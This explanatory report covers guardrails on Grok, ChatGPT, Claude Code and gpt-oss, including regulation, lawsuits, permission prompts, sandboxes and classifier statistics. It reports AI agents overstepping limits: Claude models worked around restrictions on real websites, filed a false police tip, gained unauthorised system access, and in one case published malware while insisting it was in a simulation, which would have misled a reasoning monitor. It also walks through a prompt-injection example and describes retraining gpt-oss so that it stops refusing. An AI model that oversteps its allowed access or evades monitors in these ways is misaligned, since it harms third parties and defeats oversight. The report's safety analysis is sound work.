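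Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such cases, lists a behavioural audit of X and Grok that Ofcom planned for February and March. Ofcom found that some users who had not verified their age could still reach pornography on X, and X changed its systems. On October 14 Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and how X handles complaints, and moved on to deciding whether X broke the law.

The European Commission opened its own investigation in early 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. It had not reached a decision by early December, the same week that an EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes that X had produced three annual risk reports, none of which mentioned Grok as a risk. One report classed the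 spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle questions whether a new law is more useful than enforcing the existing one.

Country bans took days and brought changes, while the formal British and European cases had produced no penalty after most of a year. But a ban is a crude remedy because it also cuts off everyone who uses Grok for other purposes.

### The argument for fewer restrictions

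xAI presents Grok as "truth-seeking", and two people with knowledge of its training project told Business Insider that the aim was "political neutrality". Musk has complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", as Fortune (2025) reported. On this view, a chatbot that declines contentious questions, or gives only the approved answer, withholds information from adults who are able to judge it.

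This is partly right. Gupta and Tanwisuth's results show that telling a model to refuse more makes it refuse more harmless requests. The February 2025 edit shows how a restriction can protect powerful people from criticism. Overcaution would also make Grok worse at finding information, checking facts and debating, which were its main uses on X according to research cited by Fontana and colleagues. That research also found that Grok's fact-checks agreed substantially with those of X's own users.

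The argument is much weaker for the images. Refusing a political question inconveniences the person who asked, but publicly posting an edited photo that undresses a stranger harms someone who never used the chatbot. Blocking such edits would inconvenience some people who want swimwear pictures of themselves, but it wouldn't restrict political speech. xAI could have set strict limits on editing photos of real people while remaining permissive about opinions.

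Vergnolle argues that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built, in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". She cites internal documents indicating that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, the service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. According to an audit of 43 incidents, summarised by Fontana and colleagues, restricting the feature to paying users made money from it without addressing the risk.

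### What xAI could have known

After the July incident, xAI found the passages it blamed by changing the instructions and comparing the results. It could have made the same comparison before release. Staff could have saved a few hundred real threads, including hostile ones, had Grok answer each under the current and proposed instructions, and read the replies that changed most. The test would have needed the full text that the live system gives the model, because the old instructions xAI blamed arrived through a code change, not an edit to the prompt.

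Part of this can be automated. *Don't Change My View* (2025) presents an audit for ideological bias and tests it on Grok 4's published prompt, comparing the original with a version rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The results suggest the method works on long, real prompts, but the paper tested only one altered version.

The image feature needed an even simpler test. Employees could have volunteered photos of themselves and asked Grok for the edits that strangers would predictably request, without having to create an illegal picture or invent a jailbreak. If each attempt had even a 3% chance of producing a sexualised image, 100 attempts would have produced at least one about 95% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰).

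A guard model like those described earlier, adapted to images, could also have checked each picture before Grok posted it. Qwen3.5, which Fontana and colleagues used without special training, would have blocked about 2% of the harmless image conversations in their data while catching most of the abusive ones. The mistaken blocks would have done little harm, since each would have denied a user one edited picture.

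xAI also had public warning. The references in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) include an article that the news site 404 Media published in May 2025, seven months before the new feature, under the headline "Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X".

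## ChatGPT and users in distress

xAI could probably have exposed the fault in Grok's image feature with a hundred test requests. Other failures appear only after someone has exchanged hundreds of messages with a chatbot. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards for people in emotional crisis can become less reliable as a conversation grows. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a user who mentions suicidal intent and gets the number of a hotline, but many messages later gets an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

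### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

OpenAI's brief explanation was that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as messages accumulate. The likely cause is that each new fragment of a reply depends on both the model's training and all the conversation it has received so far. A first message about suicide probably resembles the short examples used in safety training. After hundreds of messages, the conversation contains a long run of warm, agreeable replies, which makes another such reply more probable. By then, the first warning sign may be far back in the text, or so far back that the model no longer receives it.

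Length adds risk even if the model gets no worse. If each reply has the same independent chance *p* of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in *n* replies is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure is 1% over 10 replies and 26% over 300. A test that sends one message and grades one reply would score the model at 99.9% in both cases. It would also miss any rise in *p* later in a conversation.

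Matthew and Maria Raine, who are suing OpenAI over their son's death, argue that the company made this mistake with GPT-4o. Their *First Amended Complaint* cites GPT-5's system card, where GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in what the Raines take to be single-message tests and 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. The first score alone would have given a developer little reason to worry. The two tests used different requests, though, so conversation length may not explain the whole gap.

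### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26, the day OpenAI published its post about long conversations.

According to the Raines, OpenAI's moderation system estimated the probability that each message contained self-harm content. It flagged 377 messages, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that Adam was 16. The system also recognised injuries in photographs he uploaded, but the last image he sent, on the day he died, scored 0% for self-harm risk.

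The Raines allege that none of these flags stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT routinely refuses requests for copyrighted text. They also allege that ChatGPT gave Adam information about methods, discouraged him from letting his family find out and offered to draft a suicide note.

If these figures are right, the system had most of the evidence it needed but assessed each message separately. A 90% threshold would have left 23 flags spread over months, each easy to dismiss. Counting flags across the whole account would have revealed a rise of about eightfold in four months. It is unclear who would have seen that count, because OpenAI's August post describes human review only for users who plan to harm others. The company also admitted that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

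OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. Its lawyers said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). They also said he had told ChatGPT that people around him did not respond to his cries for help, the same article reported. They argued that he broke the terms of use and disguised his intentions to get around the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.

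OpenAI told PolitiFact that the complaint quotes his chats selectively. The company has given the court full transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot check either side's excerpts against them. J. Eli Wade-Scott, a lawyer for the family, called OpenAI's attempt to shift liability disingenuous.

Both accounts of the chats could be largely true. ChatGPT could have referred the user to a hotline a hundred times and then given answers that should never have appeared, which is the pattern OpenAI itself had described in August. The argument about disguise may matter in law, but it is a poor defence of the design, because people in a suicidal crisis often hide what they intend.

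No court has yet decided who is right. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) joined 12 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', over their opposition, and paused them until a trial judge took over. By December there were 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product, as the families argue, or a service, as OpenAI argues. Product liability law, which has stricter standards, would not cover a service.

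State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

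### Guardrails added since 2025

A week after the August post, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would route sensitive conversations to a reasoning model when a system detected signs of acute distress. The reasoning model is slower but has more opportunity to consider the safety policy before it answers. The fallback used against misuse instead sends requests to a less capable model. Routing fails if the detector misses distress that is expressed indirectly. If the detector mistakes a song lyric or a novelist's draft for distress, the user gets a slower and perhaps more guarded reply.

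**Context from earlier messages.** In May 2026 OpenAI added safety summaries to ChatGPT. These are short notes about earlier signs of danger, written by a specially trained model, that ChatGPT can use in later chats. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the notes cover only serious risks of suicide, self-harm or harm to others, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time. They address the gap the Raines describe between what ChatGPT remembered and how it treated the next message. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat an ordinary question as a warning sign.

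**Crisis lines and trusted people.** When a user expresses suicidal intent, OpenAI trains ChatGPT to suggest professional help and a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. In August 2025 the company was also considering letting adults name someone ChatGPT could contact in severe cases, and by May 2026 it listed connecting people with someone they trust among ChatGPT's responses. Both measures depend on ChatGPT detecting the intent. A referral also does little for someone who has already tried and failed to get help, as OpenAI says Adam had.

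ChatGPT has had parental controls since September 2025. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off features such as memory, and receive an alert if the system detects possible self-harm and a human reviewer agrees that the teenager seems to be in acute distress. The controls don't protect teenagers whose parents haven't set them up, and a teenager can avoid them by using a second account or another chatbot.

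In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating which users are under 18 from their stated age, the age of their account, when they are active and how they use ChatGPT. Accounts that appear to belong to minors get stricter limits on content such as graphic violence, sexual role-play and depictions of self-harm. Adults mistaken for minors can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. Teenagers mistaken for adults get the adult version and may never know about the mistake.

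**Human review.** OpenAI staff review conversations in which the system detects a plan to harm someone else. They can ban the user, and they may inform the police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI said in August 2025 that, to protect users' privacy, it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. Reviewers can correct the system's false alarms but don't see the conversations it fails to flag.

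Lawsuits over recent events have continued despite these measures. The Lebanese family in the San Francisco case allege that ChatGPT discussed death in romantic terms with their 15-year-old son, Mathias Habib, and failed to end the conversation when he expressed suicidal thoughts. He died in April 2026, after OpenAI introduced routing, parental controls and age prediction, but before it announced the safety summaries.

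### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, and published the results three weeks later in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That would be about a million people a week, based on the 700 million weekly users the plaintiffs' lawyers cite for August 2025.

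OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT's replies in real use fell short of the company's written guidelines, and ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each subject. It also had psychiatrists and psychologists judge more than 1,800 replies from the new model and older ones.

| | Suicide and self-harm | Psychosis, mania and similar | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
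| Weekly users showing signs | 0.15% | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| Estimated fall in poor replies in real use | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Automated test score, August GPT-5 | 77% | 27% | 50% |
| Automated test score, October GPT-5 | 91% | 92% | 97% |
| Fall in undesired replies according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 52% | 39% | 42% |

All the measurements show an improvement, but the clinicians saw a smaller one. On psychosis and mania, the automated tests imply that failures fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of almost 90%, while the clinicians found a drop of 39%. The comparison is rough because the automated tests compared the new model with the August GPT-5, and the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o. But OpenAI had earlier reported that the August GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, so the clinicians should have found the larger drop. One possible reason they didn't is that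 OpenAI used the same guidelines to train the model and to grade it.

The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was acceptable 71% to 77% of the time, so for some conversations there may be no single right answer for a model to learn.

For long conversations, OpenAI built a separate set of tests from realistic situations in which failure was likely, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. These tests address the weakness it had admitted in August. In May 2026 it reported that safe replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by a further 50% in tests where the danger became clear only gradually. It did not give the starting rate, so the remaining failure rate is unknown. Rises from 40% to 60% and from 60% to 90% would both be 50% improvements, but the first would leave a failure rate of 40% and the second 10%.

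Even accurate figures of this kind describe only ChatGPT's replies, not what happens to the people who read them. OpenAI has not published data that could show how often such interventions prevent harm, a question raised in City AM's *ChatGPT*. Collecting that data would mean following up with vulnerable users outside the app.

### Independent tests

Outside researchers have found similar strengths and weaknesses. *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini on 30 questions about suicide, which 13 clinicians had sorted by how risky a direct answer would be. Each chatbot was given each question 100 times. None directly answered the riskiest questions, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest ones, but the chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish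 between intermediate levels of risk. The study, published by the American Psychiatric Association, called for "further refinement", Denver7 reported. It tested one question at a time and predates the October update.

In October 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drug use, compared with 52 for GPT-4o. With so few prompts, the gap could be due to chance, but the result does not support the idea that the new model was safer. OpenAI objected that the group had used the developer interface, which lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards, and had tested an earlier version of GPT-5.

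Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, worked with a Stanford psychiatry laboratory to test chatbots in longer conversations. In November 2025 they reported that leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, handled explicit mentions of suicide fairly well in short exchanges but often missed warning signs spread across a longer one. This finding supports OpenAI's account of this weakness more than its claim to have largely fixed it.

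In a 2026 test published in *Nature Medicine*, Ramaswamy and colleagues tried invented cases on ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions. Its crisis message appeared less reliably when a patient described a specific method than when they did not, although a clinician would usually treat a patient who described one as more urgent.

### Should a chatbot keep talking?

The Raines want ChatGPT to refuse to discuss suicide methods and to end dangerous conversations. They allege that OpenAI abandoned outright refusals in May 2024, when it told the model to give users a space "to feel heard and understood" and not to "change or quit the conversation". In their view this put engagement ahead of safety.

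OpenAI objects to strict refusals because they may leave someone without support at the worst moment, perhaps someone who has told nobody else about their distress. Clinicians who advised the company wrote example replies that acknowledge the person's feelings, keep the conversation going and direct them to help. Ateev Mehrotra, a physician who worked on the study by McBain and colleagues, criticised chatbots for merely telling people to call a hotline, which leaves them to deal with the problem themselves. McBain thought Gemini might have gone too far because it refused even some requests for basic statistics.

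A chatbot can keep talking with someone about their feelings while consistently refusing to discuss methods of self-harm. Deciding when to involve another person is harder. A doctor who believes a patient is in immediate danger has a duty to act, but ChatGPT can only make suggestions unless OpenAI connects it to someone who can intervene.

Involving other people requires OpenAI to know more about its users. In September 2025 Altman wrote that the company would put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom, and that asking some adults for identification was a worthwhile trade-off. Many adults may disagree, since age prediction analyses everyone's behaviour to find the minors. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action by two users who say OpenAI misled them about privacy, because "strangers" at other companies review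 millions of conversations without users' consent. The states accuse OpenAI both of collecting children's data without proper consent and of doing too little to find out which users are children. Better age checks would help OpenAI identify children, but could also lead it to collect more of their data without proper consent.

False alarms are also hard to avoid, because the danger is rare. Suppose a million teenagers have linked accounts and 1,500 of them are at risk in a given week, which is the rate OpenAI estimates for users of all ages. The other numbers here are invented. A detector that catches 90% of the teenagers at risk and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others would flag 1,350 correctly and about 5,000 by mistake. If human reviewers then dismissed 90% of the mistakes and kept 95% of the correct flags, about 1,280 families would get a justified alert and about 500 a false one.

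When OpenAI introduced the alerts, it said that warning a parent unnecessarily was better than staying silent. This is reasonable when the parent responds with a calm conversation. But an alert could make things worse for a teenager whose distress comes from home, and fear of an alert could stop other teenagers from confiding in anyone. Careful reviewers can reduce this risk, but they have to read more of what teenagers believed was private to do so.

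### Laws on companion chatbots

California was among the first states to require some of these guardrails by law. Its SB 243, signed in October 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, and exempts customer-service bots and some others. An operator must have a published protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

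If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

If both sides' figures are right, the law would probably have changed little in Adam Raine's case. He averaged 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025, so he would have seen about one reminder a day. ChatGPT's more than 100 referrals would have looked like a success in an annual report. The duty to prevent harmful content is more demanding, but operators design their own protocols and do not have to test them in long conversations.

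On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or pose certain other dangers. Newsom argued that the bill was so broad that it could lead to a complete ban on minors' use of such products. His concern was realistic, because no developer can currently show that its chatbot will never encourage self-harm.

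New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for suicidal users and regular reminders that the chatbot is not a person, but leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general. Washington State's law, passed in 2026 and effective in January 2027, adds a ban on manipulative techniques that keep minors engaged, so it comes closer to addressing the Raines' complaint about how OpenAI designed GPT-4o.

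## Claude Code: limits on what an agent may do

A chatbot like ChatGPT mostly affects people through what they read, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also takes actions. A programmer describes a task, and the agent reads files, runs commands, edits code and opens web pages until it has finished. Other agents fill in forms or manage advertising accounts, where a mistake costs the user money.

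Filters on text, such as Llama Guard, do little to stop bad actions because the wording of a command rarely shows whether it is harmful. The same command to delete a folder could remove temporary files or a company's only records. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists mishaps from the company's log. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a program's code) from a remote server. In another, it tried to restructure a live database. Anthropic blames overeagerness, meaning the model took initiative in ways the user didn't intend. An agent can also misjudge what an action will affect, or obey instructions that an outsider has hidden in something it reads.

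### Permission prompts and allowlists

Claude Code's simplest guardrail is asking the user for permission. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default settings required approval for every file edit and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system). The exceptions are a few read-only commands, which the agent can run without asking.

Users accepted 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic later reported 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a better test. A research vendor ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, who didn't know which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143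 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People working on their own code have more to lose and may be more careful, but they also see far more prompts than these testers did.

An allowlist reduces approval prompts by naming actions that need no approval. A narrow rule, such as one for a code formatter, is fairly safe, but many users write much broader ones. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had added a rule for shell commands. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed every command and another 43% who allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because such a program can run other commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

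### A sandbox for files and network

A sandbox replaces permission prompts with limits that the operating system enforces. The user chooses which folders the agent's commands can change and which servers they can contact, and the agent works within those limits without asking. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use.

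Anthropic explains that the sandbox has to restrict both file and network access. If it restricted only files, a hijacked agent could send out any secrets it could read. With only network restrictions, the agent could escape by changing files outside the sandbox.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but the agent's file-editing tools and its connections to outside services run directly on the user's computer. Anthropic warns that any permitted network access can still leak data. A user who wants to restrict everything has to run the whole program inside a container or virtual machine. Sandboxes take work to maintain because someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs wider network access breaks the isolation.

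Software rules can have gaps too. Claude's chat app lets the model open only web addresses that the user typed or that its search tool returned, which is meant to stop a hijacked model from leaking private data. Willison (2026), who had been impressed by this design, reported in July that Ayush Paul had found a gap in it.

### Auto mode

In 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions on the user's behalf. It became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14.

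Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent search and read files, and edit files inside the project folder, where the user can review and reverse the changes. It also follows the user's narrow allowlist rules but suspends the broad ones that would let dangerous commands skip the classifier.

The classifier (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the original version) checks everything else in two stages. The first stage gives a one-word verdict and errs on the side of blocking. If the verdict is to block, the second stage reasons about the action before making the final decision.

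The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve an action, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic added this material back, the classifier became worse at judging overeager actions.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions by staff) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
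|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

Even a 0.4% false positive rate matters on long tasks. If errors were independent, an agent taking 200 such actions would hit at least one mistaken block about 55% of the time (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰). Claude Code therefore lets the agent continue after a block, giving it the reason and telling it to find a safer method without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

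In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" proposed changes to a program hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history.

An outside stress test found far more misses. According to a summary in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (20%). Some of the missed actions never reached the classifier, but the miss rate was still 70% among those that did. The test deliberately varied how much an action would affect and how risky the setting was, so the 81% figure does not estimate the miss rate in everyday work.

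Auto mode did much better in the study with paid testers, where it blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands. The classifier seems good at spotting a destructive command but much worse at working out whether the user wanted it.

The testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, so review by people this inattentive adds almost nothing to the classifier.

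Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and the comparison excludes unflagged sessions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and The Decoder reported at launch that the company also recommended running Claude Code in a sandboxed environment.

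### One injected instruction, step by step

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to fix the date format on a website, and the agent opens a help page about dates. The page contains a hidden instruction for AI assistants to post a thank-you note on the page author's message board. The software labels the page as fetched material, but the model processes the user's request and the hidden instruction as parts of one text. Only its training leads it to follow the request and ignore the instruction.

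In auto mode, a detector scans the page before the model receives it. If the hidden line looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the detector adds a warning that the text is suspect and that the agent should keep to what the user asked for.

If the agent tries to post the note anyway, the classifier compares that action with the volunteer's message about dates. It should block the post because the volunteer didn't ask for one. The hidden line can't change that decision because the classifier never receives the page.

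If the hidden line instead asked for a penguin joke at the bottom of the club's website, the classifier would not check the edit, because auto mode allows changes inside the project folder without it. The volunteer would have to spot the joke when reviewing the changes.

### Detecting injections or designing around them

A detector has to recognise hostile text that its makers may never have seen, and the guard models that Wang and colleagues tested missed most injections. Newer agents combine a detector with training and checks on actions, and they do much better.

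Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to compare coding agents in July 2026. Trajectory Labs built 72 scenarios in which a successful prompt injection would cause irreversible harm, such as fraud or the loss of sensitive data, and ran each one 10 times.

| Agent | Attacks succeeding with automatic checks | Attacks succeeding without them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
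| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without auto mode. If each of the three models faced all 720 attempts, only about two attacks succeeded, so auto mode had very little to stop. The zero with auto mode on is therefore mostly evidence of the models' own resistance. OpenAI's checks had more attacks to stop and reduced successful ones by about 70%.

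The attacks had been tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't show how these agents would fare against an attacker who adapted to them. OpenAI also released a new version of its checks shortly before Anthropic published the results.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that doesn't depend on recognising hostile text. On the bird club's website, it would work roughly like this:

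- A planning model reads only the volunteer's request and writes a short program: open the help page, extract the date format, insert it into the site's code.
- A second model, which has no tools, reads the page and returns the format.
- Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from. Before each action it checks rules such as "never send members' addresses to a destination found on a web page".

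The hidden line can't add a step, such as posting a message on a stranger's board, because the model that chose the steps never read it. It could still corrupt the extracted date format, so the club might end up with the wrong dates.

This protection makes the agent less useful. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as banking and travel, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, while an undefended system completed 84%. The loss would probably be larger in programming, where the next step often depends on what the agent has just read. A programmer who says "follow the installation instructions on this page" wants the agent to take its actions from the page, which CaMeL prevents. Someone also has to write the rules and approve exceptions, which can bring back the habit of clicking "approve".

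Auto mode's classifier applies part of the same idea by ignoring fetched text. The agent still reads that text and decides what to do next, so auto mode is more flexible than CaMeL but offers no comparable guarantee.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Agents can also overstep when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways the company hadn't intended. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required an access token or a fee, and got around limits on its own tool for opening web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

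The company calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given. Other cases need a different explanation. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. In this case, the task itself gave the model a reason to use a stranger's website.

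Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It says the new tools blocked every case it described. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company didn't say how many incidents it found or how many transcripts it reviewed, so outsiders can't work out how common the behaviour is. The suspension also has a downside for safety, because some of these tests used real websites to see how Claude handles real tasks. OpenAI has also disclosed cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models.

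Anthropic had already reported four more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. In the case that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't.

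Anthropic re-ran parts of that session with clearer signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that it might cause harm, but its behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident, an internal research model stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real, but it carried on in most re-runs.

A monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. This supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier. But that classifier would have blocked only two of the three incidents Anthropic tested it on. The company believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all three.

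Isolation works only if people set it up. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5's hacking ability, it deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The Institute has since changed its practice on internet access.

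Before these incidents, Anthropic knew that its models could be reckless and had described milder examples in earlier system cards. But its pre-release tests had not shown that the models could misbehave this severely. It had never tested them on a cybersecurity exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits. In August it added a live classifier that blocks attempts to break out of a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains.

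### Limits that don't depend on judgement

Ordinary code can check whether a server is on an approved list or whether a purchase costs more than $50, but not whether a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" meant to include the ones colleagues are using.

Fixed limits are most justified where a mistake would be irreversible or would harm someone who never agreed to use the agent. For example, an agent repairing a shop's database can work on a copy, and one that books travel can use a prepaid card. An Anthropic employee once asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a role with full control of the account. Auto mode detected the mismatch, but no classifier would have been needed if the agent's own account had been unable to grant that role.

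These limits prevent some useful work. An agent restricted to a copy can't fix a fault that occurs only in the live system, and one without internet access can't read current documentation or install new software. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more code changes, though the most productive teams may have adopted it first. If a sandbox interferes with their work too often, some users will turn it off, as many already do with permission prompts.

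Auto mode now has a category of "hard denies", which are actions the classifier is supposed never to approve, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to run the command personally or leave auto mode. The rule works only if the classifier detects the action, and the original version missed 57 of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Cutting off network access would have stopped all 57, but it would also have blocked uploads the user wanted.

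## gpt-oss: what is left of guardrails when anyone can download the model

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that lets anyone run and modify them. The larger one fits on a single high-end graphics processor, and the smaller one runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Users can therefore have their own copy of the model, whereas a programmer who switches off many of Claude Code's limits is still using a model on servers that Anthropic controls.

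### What disappears with the download

Someone who runs gpt-oss at home has no account for OpenAI to close and leaves no logs for it to review. OpenAI's filters don't check the requests or the answers. If OpenAI discovers a dangerous fault, it can publish a corrected version, but it can't change or recall the copies people already have.

A deployer can rebuild some of this by adding a guard model and keeping its own logs. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that some businesses will need extra safeguards to match those in OpenAI's own products. These safeguards protect the business's customers, but they don't stop someone who downloads the model to misuse it, because that person won't install them.

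gpt-oss-120b also follows a deployer's written instructions less reliably than OpenAI's closed model o4-mini. In tests where a user tried to override the system prompt, gpt-oss-120b followed the system prompt 78% of the time, compared with 92% for o4-mini. The two models were about equally resistant to known jailbreaks.

Trained refusals are part of the downloaded file, but modest retraining removes them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI researchers retrained gpt-oss to refuse almost no unsafe requests without reducing its general ability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note that earlier attempts to make refusals resist tampering consistently failed within several hundred training steps, and often much sooner.

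One explanation, from a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, is that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model already has. Refusal training teaches a model when to withhold information but doesn't remove that information, so an attacker doesn't have to teach it again.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

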